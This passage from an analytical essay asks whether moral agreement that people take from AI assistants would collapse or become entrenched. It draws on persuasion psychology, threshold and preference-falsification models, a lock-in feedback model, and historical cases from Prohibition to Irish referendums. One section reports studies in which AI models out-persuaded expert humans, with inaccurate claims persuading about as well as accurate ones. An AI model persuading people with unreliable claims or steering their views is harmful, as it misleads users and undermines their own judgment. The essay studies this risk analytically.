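*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) reviews research on moral convictions. People see these convictions as absolute and true for everyone, hold them with great confidence, and are unwilling to look for information that might correct them. As a result, people can be dogmatic about a moralized issue whether or not they are right about it. This is close to Mill's description of a creed that keeps out fresh convictions, and it is the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts.

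Regarding a view as moral isn't enough to make it resistant to persuasion, though. The people who read an attack on equality without preparation presumably considered equality a moral value, but they were still easier to persuade than those who had prepared.

### People who are sure of their defences

How easily a view is overturned also depends on whether its holder ever meets a good argument against it. McGuire thought people mostly avoid such arguments, so their beliefs stay safe and untested. In 2004, Dolores Albarracín and Amy Mitchell reported an exception in their study of defensive confidence, a person's belief that they could successfully defend their attitudes against a challenge. People with more of it were more willing to look at information that opposed their attitudes, and they changed their attitudes more as a result.

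Confidence of this kind may have little to do with having good answers, since people can overestimate how well they could explain a view. Someone who believes euthanasia is wrong but knows they can't explain why may avoid debating it and keep the view for life, while someone who wrongly thinks they could explain it may seek out a debate and change their mind. If AI assistants leave people feeling well informed about moral questions, people may become more willing to hear the other side but also quicker to give in to it.

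Later studies of confidence have produced conflicting results. In *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias*, an experiment on treatments for depression, less confident Germans tended to choose blog posts that agreed with them, which fits Albarracín and Mitchell's account. But *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags* cites research in which very confident people preferred information that supported their views, as well as a meta-analysis in which confidence reduced that preference. Many studies measure only people's confidence that they are right, which may have different effects from confidence that they could win an argument.

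### Resistance in defence of a false belief

McGuire told his students at the end that he had prepared all the messages "strictly for propaganda purposes, without any necessary regard for the evidence or expert opinion". These included the refutations, so a student who kept believing in yearly chest X-rays may have done so because of a made-up fact. By current medical advice, the message attacking that belief was closer to the truth.

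Inoculation therefore works for false beliefs as well as true ones. A segregationist could use it to prepare children for arguments for racial equality, by giving them a feeble version of each argument and a confident reply. The children would probably resist the real arguments better, but they would understand the matter less well than a child who had heard nothing, because they would have learned to dismiss considerations they ought to weigh.

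People's resistance to giving up a view is very weak evidence that they understand it. They may hold on to it because they can answer the objection, because they have learned a bad answer, or because they do not listen. Understanding a view sometimes even makes people less resistant. Someone who knows why promises matter will recognize a good reason for breaking one, which a person who knows only that people must keep promises may miss.

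### When an unexamined view gives way

The studies of truisms and those of moral conviction seem to contradict each other because they concern very different beliefs. Few people have strong feelings about yearly chest X-rays or see having them as part of who they are, and their friends wouldn't be shocked if they stopped. People hold an unexamined belief of this kind mainly because they have never heard an objection to it. Incest, by contrast, disgusts people, nearly everyone they know condemns it, and they would be alarmed to find themselves changing their minds about it. All of this would still support the prohibition even if people lost every argument for it.

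Emotion is probably part of the difference, since Decety and colleagues report that feelings such as disgust and guilt help turn an ordinary preference into a moral one. Identity may also be part of it, since Bardi and Goodwin note that psychologists expect values to change less than attitudes because people see values as central to who they are. Social support matters too, because the people around someone can make it harder to change sides. No experiment has varied emotion, identity and social support while also varying how well people knew the arguments, so this explanation comes from comparing studies that used different beliefs and kinds of attack.

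A moral view that someone has just taken from an AI assistant would usually be more like the belief in chest X-rays. The person who asked whether to pay for a brother's degree came to accept that refusing was fine during a short, private conversation. The view was not part of how they saw themselves, and their family may never have heard of it. If the aunt now says that refusing is shameful, she can appeal to feeling and family custom, while the person has a sentence or two about autonomy to answer her with. Teng and colleagues found shifts that seemed to last two weeks after a conversation with a chatbot, but nobody was arguing with the participants during that time as the aunt would.

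This person does have one reason to keep the view, since it saves them money, and people can be stubborn about opinions that suit them. They can also ask the assistant how to answer the aunt, which McGuire's students could not do. If the reply is good, the view may survive several family arguments even though the person understands it no better than before. How well it resists would then depend on whether the assistant keeps supplying answers and whether the person trusts those answers more than they trust the aunt.

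Other advice fits what people already feel. When an assistant tells a parent that it is wrong to humiliate a child, the parent may already have painful memories of being humiliated. The advice adds a little confidence to a conviction that emotion, and usually other people, already support. A clever argument for humiliating children would probably not persuade the parent, even if the parent could not answer it.

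A view could also move from one group to the other as it spreads. Decety and colleagues write that seeing what most other people do strongly influences whether someone regards a behavior as moral. If many people took the same advice about brothers and money and acted on it, their circle might come to see refusing to pay as the decent thing to do, and their children might grow up finding the aunt's opinion strange. Mill expected a doctrine to weaken when a new generation inherited it without having to defend it. The research on moral conviction suggests that this generation might forget the grounds for the doctrine while becoming harder to talk out of it. A view learned from an assistant would then be easiest to overturn early on, before people had built feelings and customs around it.

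## How agreement can fail across a whole population

If the aunt persuades one person that refusing to pay for a brother's degree is shameful, millions of others who took the same advice may still think refusing is fine. The fifth premise is that they would all tend to lose this view at about the same time. But each of them could be easy to persuade and still change their mind at a different time. A few might drop the view each week while others adopted it, and the level of agreement would hardly change.

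Agreement can collapse suddenly only if something connects people's changes of mind. They might all rely on the same defence of the view, they might copy one another, or the source that gave them the view might change.

### One defence for everybody

Suppose 1,000 people hold a moral view, each for a different reason, and each reason has a 10 percent chance of meeting an objection that defeats it. If people drop the view when their reason fails, and the failures are independent, about 100 people will drop it. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so the number who do will almost always lie between 70 and 130.

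Now suppose that all 1,000 people rely on one reason, with the same 10 percent chance of defeat. Each person is as likely to drop the view as before, and the average number who drop it is still 100. But the actual number is now either zero, with a 90 percent chance, or all 1,000, with a 10 percent chance.

The table adds a case in between, in which groups of 100 people share a reason.

| Reasons among 1,000 people | Average number who drop the view | Standard deviation | Chance that more than half drop it |
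|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, one each | 100 | 9.5 | Practically zero |
| 10, each shared by 100 people | 100 | 95 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 1, shared by everyone | 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 |

Even ten independent reasons make a general collapse of agreement very unlikely. Nobody appears to have counted how many different reasons people have for a view they took from AI assistants. Russo and colleagues found that models keep appealing to a small set of values, which suggests the number could be low.

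The calculation assumes that the objection reaches everyone and that people give up a view when they lose their reason for it. The students who condemned Julie and Mark kept their view after losing their reasons. People may also have more than one reason for a view. If everyone relied on the same three reasons, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of being defeated, the chance of losing all three would be 1 in 1,000. An assistant that gave all its users the same three good reasons would still leave them with a shared defence, but that defence would be much less likely to fail.

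People who accepted only the assistant's verdict also share a trust in the assistant. A scandal that discredited it could weaken their belief in all of its verdicts at once. But in the experiment by Landes and colleagues, useless advice did little to stop people from deferring, so the scandal might have to be very large.

A common source also makes the agreement easier to repair. If a new objection to the view becomes popular, people can ask their assistants about it, and a good reply could reach most of them within days.

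### When people watch one another

People may also abandon a view because they see others abandoning it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed how this process can produce very different results in nearly identical groups. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will do it too. His main example was joining a riot, but he meant the model to cover any choice between two actions whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each.

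Suppose 100 bus passengers live in the town where everyone gives up seats to older people, and each would openly abandon the custom after seeing a certain number of others do so. That number, the passenger's threshold, is different for each of them and ranges from 0 to 99. When an older person gets on, the passenger with a threshold of 0 stays seated. The passenger with a threshold of 1 sees this and does the same. Those two are enough for the passenger with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have abandoned the custom.

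If the passenger whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first passenger would stay seated as before, but nobody would follow a single example, so the other 99 would keep the custom. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter's general rule is that if a proportion r of the group has acted by one step, the proportion who have acted by the next step is F(r), the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than r. The process stops when F(r) equals r. F(1%) is 2% in the first group, so the change continues, but 1% in the second, so it stops there.

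Granovetter warned that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does. The two towns differ by one passenger, so a visitor would be wrong to conclude that nobody in the first had ever really believed in the custom, or that it was deeply rooted in the second. Whether a view suddenly collapses or survives is therefore poor evidence of whether people held it as a dead dogma or understood it.

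The example exaggerates how much can depend on one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to one person's threshold. For instance, the change can start again if the passenger with a threshold of 2 sometimes stays seated after seeing only one other person do so.

Also, thresholds matter only where people can see what others do. Everyone on a bus can see who stands up, but few people know what their neighbors think about paying for a brother's degree, or what an assistant told them about it. A view that people adopted in private and seldom discuss has some protection against this kind of collapse, but would lose it if the view became a visible custom.

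### Feigned agreement

Agreement can also collapse because many people were only pretending to agree. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, where people under social pressure publicly profess a view they do not privately hold. Kuran (1989) used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

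In Kuran's model, each person chooses which side to support in public. Supporting the more popular side brings a better reputation, but anyone who has to lie to do so gives up some integrity. As the opposition seems to grow, joining it does less harm to a person's reputation. Those who privately oppose the government most strongly join first, which makes it safer for others to follow. In one of Kuran's worked examples, the government keeps everyone's public support as long as people expect less than 20 percent to side with the opposition. Once they expect more than that, everyone eventually changes sides. This can happen without any change in private opinions. Kuran's later paper *Now out of Never* (1991) explains the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 in the same way.

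A shallow consensus is different because the people in it mean what they say. Kuran treats a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, so a ballot would distinguish the two cases. People who were only pretending to agree would vote against the official view, and publishing the result could bring it down. In a shallow consensus, people would vote for the view they profess, and publishing the result would reassure them that their neighbors really agreed, so overturning the view would require changing their minds.

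*From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) showed how quickly news about other people's opinions can change what people will do openly. The researchers recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. They told some that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 election and others that Hillary Clinton had won the county. Both statements were true. Everyone could then earn a small reward by authorizing a donation to an anti-immigration organization. Half were told that their decisions would stay anonymous, while the rest had reason to think that other participants from the area could identify them.

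Among those who heard that Clinton had won, 30 percent authorized the donation in private and 20 percent in public. Among those who heard that Trump had won, 31 percent did so in private and 33 percent in public. The news about Trump removed the gap between private and public behavior without noticeably changing private behavior. It also raised people's average estimate of the share of local voters who held an anti-immigrant view, from about 43 to 50 percent.

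In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues had about 1,800 Democrats split $2 with someone who had made the donation. The Democrats gave more to a person who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won than to donors in the other conditions. The researchers suggest this is because such a person might have donated to fit in, so the donation revealed less about their real opinion. If so, open dissent can become safer even when people who dislike it have not changed their own views.

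These results fit Kuran's account, but they give little support to the idea that a sincere consensus collapses in the same way. About 70 percent of people refused the donation in private whichever result they heard, so their refusal did not depend on believing that most of their neighbors agreed. Immigration is a familiar subject, though, and people might abandon a view more quickly if they had recently taken it from an AI assistant. The experiment also measured private choices only within one sitting, and hearing others speak openly for months could change what people think.

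Agreement formed through AI advice is probably sincere at first, as the results of Venerina and colleagues suggest, but it may not stay that way. If refusing to pay became customary, relatives who agreed with the aunt might stop saying so, and some of the apparent agreement would be feigned. Pretence can also turn into sincere belief over time. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argued that when people stop voicing an opinion for long enough, others may never think of it. Children who grew up hearing only the professed view would then hold it sincerely and without examining it.

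### A change at the source

Granovetter and Kuran describe changes that spread from person to person. When many people get their moral views from the same assistants, a developer can change the advice they all hear without any of them influencing each other. OpenAI, for example, has automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Suppose an update made the most popular assistant stress what siblings owe each other instead of autonomy. People who then asked about paying for a brother's degree would get different advice, but people who had asked only once, a year earlier, would not hear about the change.

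The effect would therefore depend on how often people ask and how much one answer changes their views. No study appears to have followed users' moral views through a change of default. The closest evidence, from experiments in which AI tries to persuade people, suggests that the pressure could be strong but might not last.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 participants. In the experiments on attitudes, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, talking to an AI moved ratings by about 14 points in the first two experiments. The human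 persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the policies and prepare in advance. They moved ratings by about 8 points.

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans. The AI had an advantage on all ten policies and in nearly every group of participants the researchers examined. This breadth matters for the fifth premise because a pressure that moves most kinds of people the same way is more likely to produce a common shift than one that affects only a few kinds.

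*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results on whether tailoring an argument to the individual makes it more persuasive. In one, messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, but in another, tailoring made little difference. If a general argument works nearly as well as a personal one, the same few paragraphs could persuade a large part of a population.

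The effects in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment, people were asked to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

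Even if everyone in a country heard a persuasive case against a moral view in the same month, much of the change in their views might disappear within the year. A revised default in an AI system could have a more lasting effect because users would keep encountering it. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

Their AI models also tried to persuade people, which developers such as OpenAI tell their assistants not to do by default. A change to an assistant's usual answers would normally put less pressure on people. And the participants discussed government policies, on which people expect to hear arguments, so the results may not apply to questions such as what someone owes a brother.

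Rival assistants could instead divide the population by product. If one company's assistant argued for helping the brother and another's argued for refusing, one might draw its users away from the shared view while the other kept its users in it. That would end the consensus, but it would not be the collapse that the fifth premise describes, because many people would still hold the old view and could defend it to the others.

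If all the leading assistants changed in the same direction, the shift would be more uniform. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

### Feedback that entrenches a view

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the opposite prediction. Developers train models on what people write, people take views from the models, and later models learn those views from people. Qiu and colleagues argue that this loop makes a population more uniform and more confident, until opposing evidence can hardly change its beliefs.

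The mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements of it. At every step, people combine their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, while the AI combines everyone's latest estimates into a new one. λ₂ measures each person's trust in the AI, and λ₁ measures the AI's trust in each person. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a lower value means discounting it. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence more than once.

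The outcome depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ measure the two kinds of trust. If it is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the true value. If it is greater than 1, the double counting makes confidence grow exponentially. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and soon carry too little weight to correct early errors, so the whole group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 people and one AI, this happens once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1.

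That level of trust seems low, but the condition becomes harder to meet if the AI gives each person less weight in a larger group. If it weighted each of the 100 people at 0.01, λ₂ would have to exceed 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. Any value except the exact truth also counts as wrong in their theorem, so it does not establish how large the error would be.

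They then simulated the process in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary, after which the simulated people revised their views. On all four subjects tested, opinions converged near one end of the range. This shows that the loop can produce uniformity, but the simulated people were copies of one language model following instructions to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence from the world.

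Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a record of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three of the switches to a newer model version that they could study.

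Other measures were less consistent for one of the switches. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users, variety appeared to decline after switches on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred and call for randomized experiments.

The measure is also a poor guide to agreement. Two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate with ChatGPT use much the same concepts, so variety could fall because users' interests narrowed, even if their opinions stayed as far apart as ever. The data are early evidence that users' messages may change in some way when the model changes, but much weaker evidence that users' moral views are converging or becoming fixed.

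A group entrenched in one belief can still change its mind suddenly if its members keep consulting the same source. In Qiu and colleagues' equations, people remember their own measurements but not the AI's earlier advice, and at each step they combine those measurements with the AI's current estimate. If a developer changed the AI's estimate after the group had become certain of one value, and fixed it at a different value with equally high confidence, everyone's estimate would move almost all the way to the new value at the next step, since the group's estimates had been stable only because the AI's was. Qiu and colleagues do not consider this case, but it follows from their rule for combining estimates.

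The equations leave out people's memory of old advice, as well as their friends, habits and experiences. Still, a person who asks an assistant about family duties every week may hold a steady view for years without ever learning to support it. If the assistant's advice then changed, that person would receive the new view through the same habit of asking, as would everyone else who relied on the assistant in this way, though it is unknown how far they would follow it.

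### When easy reversal is an advantage

Mill assumes for his argument that the agreed view is true, so any collapse of agreement looks like a loss. In practice, people cannot be sure which of their shared views are true. Qiu and colleagues give slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs on which a population might converge. If AI assistants had spread a moral error of that kind, it would be better for people to hold it weakly, because critics might then correct it in a few years. An error that people had built their identities and customs around could last for generations.

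This advantage depends on what causes the reversal. People who give way to any argument will abandon a true view as readily as a false one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in attitude. Participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart. Low resistance would therefore make errors easier to introduce as well as to correct.

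A developer can change an assistant's moral advice without giving users any argument. Such a change could correct bad advice for millions of users in a day, or spread the developer's mistake just as fast. Users would be better protected if they gave up a view when they met a good objection and kept it when they met a bad one. That would require them to judge objections for themselves, an ability Mill thought people lose when nobody argues with them.

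## Historical cases of moral agreement that gave way or held

Moral agreements have collapsed before, and votes and polls track some of the collapses closely. To judge whether a case supports Mill's argument, it helps to ask whether people sincerely held the view, whether they had met the arguments against it, what pressure it came under, and how fast opinion changed.

A historical case supports Mill's argument if people sincerely agreed, had seldom heard the opposing view, and gave up their own soon after hearing it. If they had only pretended to agree, had argued about the question for decades, or changed their minds because of an economic crisis, something else probably explains the change.

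### American Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, can look like a consensus that failed. The House of Representatives approved it in 1917 by 282 votes to 128. The states completed ratification in January 1919, and in the end only Connecticut and Rhode Island refused. In December 1933 the states ratified another amendment repealing it, making it the only amendment ever repealed.

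But state legislatures had ratified the ban, and voters were less united. In a November 1919 referendum, Ohio voters rejected ratification by 479 votes out of about a million. In 1922 the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed out millions of ballots on Prohibition. About 39 percent of respondents wanted the government to enforce the law, 41 percent wanted it to allow light wine and beer, and the rest wanted repeal. The respondents were not a representative sample, and the same method led the magazine to predict the wrong winner of the 1936 presidential election. Still, the poll would have to be off by an enormous margin to have missed a consensus for enforcement.

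Supporters of the ban had also faced decades of opposition from brewers, saloon owners and many Catholic and German-American voters. But temperance teaching in schools did resemble the conditions Mill feared. By the early twentieth century, every state required schools to teach the dangers of alcohol, often from textbooks that temperance campaigners had approved. A child who learned only from these books got reasons for abstaining but no practice in answering objections, though the child might still have met a different view at home, for example from a father who drank beer.

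It took much more than a slight argument to end Prohibition. Americans lived with the law for more than a decade and saw bootlegging, gang violence and police corruption. Then the Depression came, and legal brewing promised jobs and tax revenue. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a lifelong teetotaler who had given money to the campaign for the ban, announced in 1932 that he favored repeal because drinking had increased and respect for the law had declined. He still thought people should not drink, but he no longer believed a ban would stop them.

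Other people seem to have learned from experience too. In *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (2016), the economist Camilo García-Jimeno modelled how city residents learned about the costs of enforcement from the crime around them. He found that this learning could account for much of why opinion changed differently from city to city.

In 1933, about 73 percent of voters chose pro-repeal delegates to the state conventions that would decide whether to end Prohibition. If the *Literary Digest* poll was roughly right, about 60 percent had already wanted a weaker law or none in 1922. The two votes were on different questions, but they suggest that public opinion changed much less than the Constitution did.

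### Catholic teaching in Ireland

Ireland comes closer to Mill's description. Its 1937 constitution prohibited divorce, and the political scientist Theresa Reidy writes in *The 2018 abortion referendum* that most voters were comfortable with its conservative values until at least the 1960s. Only a referendum can change the constitution, so referendum results show how voters moved away from Catholic teaching.

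| Year | Proposal | Percent voting for the more liberal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Ban abortion in the constitution | 33 |
| 1986 | Allow divorce | 36 |
| 1992 | Rule out risk of suicide as a ground for abortion | 65 |
| 1995 | Allow divorce | 50 |
| 2002 | Rule out risk of suicide as a ground for abortion | 50 |
| 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | 62 |
| 2018 | Remove the abortion ban | 66 |

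The figures for 1992 and 2002 exaggerate liberal support, because some opponents of abortion rejected those proposals for not being strict enough.

Ireland's 1983 abortion ban, the Eighth Amendment, was already a response to opposition. According to Girvin's *Social Change and Moral Politics* (1986), activists pressed the political parties for it to counter growing secularism. But many voters had probably thought little about the case against it. *Abortion referendums in Ireland* (Reidy, 2019) recounts that campaigners for the ban relied on the slogan "Abortion is Murder" and that hard cases got little attention in the debate. Reidy also reports Paddy O'Carroll's judgment that the political culture at the time did not tolerate opposing views.

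The hard cases came later. In 1992 the authorities obtained an order to stop a 14-year-old girl, pregnant after a rape, from travelling to Britain for an abortion. On appeal, the Supreme Court ruled that the threat of suicide was a ground for a legal abortion. In 2012 Savita Halappanavar died in a Galway hospital after complications from a miscarriage, partly because it was unclear when the law allowed doctors to intervene. Reidy argues that by 2018 voters were fully aware of these complexities, and that campaigners who rejected abortion in all circumstances struggled to reach them.

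This part of the story fits Mill's argument well. People had supported a general rule without considering what it would require in the case of a raped child. Even in 2018, the campaign to keep the ban did not address the government's main practical argument, that Irish women were already having abortions in England or taking pills at home (politicalreform.ie, *Analysis of the abortion (8th amendment) referendum, May 2018*, 2018).

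Yet voters did not drop the ban at the first good objection. Opposition rose from 33 to 66 percent in 35 years, just under one percentage point a year, and the two sides argued in public for much of that time. Votes for the ban fell only from 840,000 to 720,000, while votes against it rose from 420,000 to over 1.4 million.

Many of those new opponents had been too young to vote in 1983. *The Death of Conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an exit poll in which 87 percent of voters under 25 supported repeal, compared with 30 percent of those over 75. The over-75s had been at least 40 in 1983, and in 2018 they divided much as the whole electorate had in 1983. The comparison is rough, because the poll included fewer than 200 of them. If they had been more conservative than average in 1983, as seems likely, some had since changed sides. Pat Lyons, whose earlier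 research politicalreform.ie cites, concluded that Ireland became more liberal both because people changed their minds and because younger voters replaced older ones.

Mill expected a doctrine to decay when a new generation inherited it and repeated it without understanding it. Young Irish voters, however, grew up while their elders were arguing about the doctrine, and most of them voted against it.

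They also grew up with a weaker Church. Elkink and colleagues report that weekly Mass attendance fell from 90 percent in 1973 to 48 percent in 2001 and 30 percent in the 2018 exit poll. Trust in the Church fell from just over 50 percent in 1981 to just over 20 percent in 2008. Belief in God fell only from 97 to 92 percent over the same period, but people stopped treating the Church as a guide to family life.

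The Catholic Church's teachings on different subjects seem to have lost support together in Ireland. Across constituencies, the 2018 vote on abortion had a correlation of 0.95 with the 2015 vote on same-sex marriage and 0.91 with the 1995 vote on divorce, where 1 would be a perfect match. We would expect this if many people's views on all three questions depended on how far they trusted one adviser, the Church, but also if some places had more young people or fewer farmers, so the correlations don't show that trust was the cause. The Church also lost trust over decades, whereas a scandal might discredit an AI assistant suddenly.

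The constitutional ban on abortion may have made the final change look more dramatic. According to politicalreform.ie, the ban blocked gradual reform and built up demand for more radical change. Without it, politicians might have allowed abortion in a few hard cases, and there would never have been a referendum to show how much further the public was willing to go.

### The divorce campaigns

The fastest changes of opinion in Ireland went in the other direction. In 1986 the government called a referendum on divorce, nearly certain that it would win. Nine weeks later it lost heavily, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Irish Vote Overwhelmingly Against Move to Lift Ban on Divorce*. Support for divorce also shrank during the 1995 campaign, according to Keenan's *The divorce referendum 2019*. Two weeks before the vote, Alan Murdoch of *The Independent* reported a poll in which support had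 dropped six points in a fortnight, to 52 percent. The proposal passed by about 9,000 votes out of 1.6 million.

In both campaigns, the newer, liberal opinion weakened under attack. Many people had come to think that the state should allow divorce, but they had not yet heard a determined campaign against a particular proposal. Murdoch noted that opponents in 1995 said little about Catholic doctrine and stressed social and economic harm. These arguments moved a significant number of voters within weeks, which supports the fourth premise better than anything that happened to the Catholic view of abortion.

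A more mundane explanation is that people often like a reform in principle and then dislike the details. The Oireachtas Library & Research Service, which serves the Irish parliament, observes in *Explaining the outcome of rejected referendums* (2018) that early polls favored many of the proposals that voters later rejected. The pattern is therefore not unique to moral questions. Some voters may also have had good reasons to worry about what divorce would do to a dependent wife's income.

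By 2018 Irish liberals had been arguing about abortion for 35 years, and support for repeal barely moved during the campaign. Red C's polls put repeal at an average of 70 percent among decided voters, and it won 66 percent of the vote. Elkink and colleagues found that people who knew more about the Citizens' Assembly were more likely to vote for repeal, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to abortion. The Assembly's randomly chosen members had heard experts on both sides before recommending a referendum. But people who knew more about the Assembly may have differed from other voters in many ways, so the result does not prove that its discussions persuaded anyone other than its members.

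### Eastern Europe in 1989

In Eastern Europe, agreement seemed to vanish within months. In May 1989, East Germany's rulers announced that almost 99 percent of voters had approved the official candidates in local elections. In November, crowds crossed the Berlin Wall. When East Germans voted freely in March 1990, the former ruling party, under a new name, won about 16 percent of the vote.

Kuran argues that before the revolutions of 1989, people had been hiding their opposition to communism. If he is right, the revolutions support Mill much less than they seem to, because a dead dogma is an opinion that people really hold. If people had instead sincerely believed in communism until that autumn, its collapse would be one of the most spectacular failures of an unexamined creed on record.

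Surveys suggest that sincere belief in Marxism-Leninism had mostly gone before the protests began, at least among the young. *The East German Revolution of 1989* (Dale, 1999) reproduces survey results for apprentices. The share who identified strongly with it fell from 46 percent in 1975 to 28 percent in 1981, 14 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in May 1989, when 56 percent identified with it barely or not at all. Pending applications to emigrate rose from 21,500 in 1980 to 125,400 in the first half of 1989. Yet in 1988 the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski still rated East Germany one of the two least crisis-prone of 15 communist states.

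The slow decline among apprentices is harder to explain by pretence alone. If nearly half of them believed in the official doctrine in 1975, then it lost most of its young believers in 14 years while the state protected it from open criticism, much as Mill would have expected. Joppke, in *Intellectuals, Nationalism, and the Exit from Communism*, cites Daniel Chirot's view that communism died more from "ideological exhaustion" than from economic trouble or organized opposition.

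But young East Germans had access to opposing views. Most households could receive West German television, and visits to West Germany on urgent family business rose from about 100,000 in 1985 to 1.5 million in 1988. Dale quotes a complaint in a 1987 secret-police report that returning visitors told their colleagues about the range of goods in Western shops. The doctrine seems to have faded because people kept comparing it with what they saw, rather than because they had nothing to compare it with. Some of the apparent decline may have occurred because apprentices became more willing to tell researchers what they had thought all along.

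### American opinion on torture

American policy on torture changed quickly after September 11, 2001. In a secret memorandum of August 1, 2002, Justice Department lawyers examined ten interrogation techniques for use on a prisoner and denied that they were torture. One was waterboarding, which makes a person feel that they are drowning. Accounts of these years often describe the American public as giving up its objection to torture too, out of fear.

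The public did not change nearly as fast. Gronke, Rejali and colleagues (2010), in *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, collected 32 polls, in which an average of 55 percent opposed torture and 41 percent supported it. The questions generally implied that torture would yield useful information. A month after the September 11 attacks, for instance, Gallup asked whether people would let the government torture known terrorists who had details of future attacks, and 53 percent said no while 45 percent said yes.

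The first majorities in favor of torture appeared in June 2009, by 52 to 47 percent, and November 2009, by 54 to 41. President Obama had banned the harsh techniques that January. Pollsters worded their questions differently, so the best evidence of a trend comes from the Pew Research Center, which asked the same question ten times. The share who thought torture was often or sometimes justified was 43 percent in July 2004, 44 percent in February 2009, and 54 percent in November 2009.

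Gronke and colleagues suggest that torture had become a partisan symbol. Former Vice President Dick Cheney was publicly defending the interrogations at the time, and Republicans could show that they were tough on terrorism by agreeing with him. If this is right, some people changed their answers out of party loyalty, years after the most frightening period and without any new argument for torture.

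There was also probably no consensus against torture to lose. Gronke and colleagues counted people who said torture was rarely justified as opponents of it. In Pew Research Center's *Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture* (2009), 15 percent said that torture was often justified, 34 percent sometimes, 22 percent rarely and 25 percent never. So only a quarter accepted the absolute ban in the United Nations convention against torture, which the United States had ratified in 1994. All 32 polls were taken after the attacks, so they cannot show whether the absolute ban had once been more popular.

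People also disagreed about what they were rejecting. In two polls from 2004 that described techniques without calling them torture, about four in five people opposed holding a prisoner's head under water, but about two in three accepted keeping a prisoner awake. This resembles the loss of meaning that Mill described, in which people share a phrase without a settled idea of what it covers. But respondents may instead have thought carefully and decided that sleep deprivation is not torture, and the pollsters didn't ask for their reasons.

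Later surveys found Americans divided over torture. In December 2014 the Senate published a report on the CIA's interrogations, and polls led to headlines saying that most Americans supported torture, according to *Are Americans really okay with torture?* In Pew's poll that month, 51 percent said the CIA's methods had been justified and 29 percent said they had not. When Pew asked in January 2017 whether torture was ever acceptable, 48 percent said yes and 49 percent said no. Fear may have led more people to accept torture, but public support grew later and by less than the usual story suggests.

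Part of that story came from people misjudging one another's views. In a national survey just before the 2008 election, Gronke and colleagues asked respondents for their own opinion of torture and then for their guess at the average American's. Nearly two-thirds overestimated support for torture. The 15 percent who thought it was often justified believed that more than a third of the public agreed with them. Those who thought it was never justified judged public opinion most accurately. Anyone who relied on supporters' impressions would have concluded that a consensus against torture had collapsed, when most of its opponents had not changed their minds.

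### The rejection of slavery

The rejection of slavery has lasted much longer, with far less opposition. When Mill published *On Liberty* in 1859, Americans held nearly four million people in slavery, and forced labor had educated defenders on both sides of the Atlantic. In 1850 Mill had replied in print to one of them, Thomas Carlyle, who wanted to compel freed Black people in the West Indies to work. In Virginia, George Fitzhugh claimed in 1857 that slaves lived better than free workers in northern factories.

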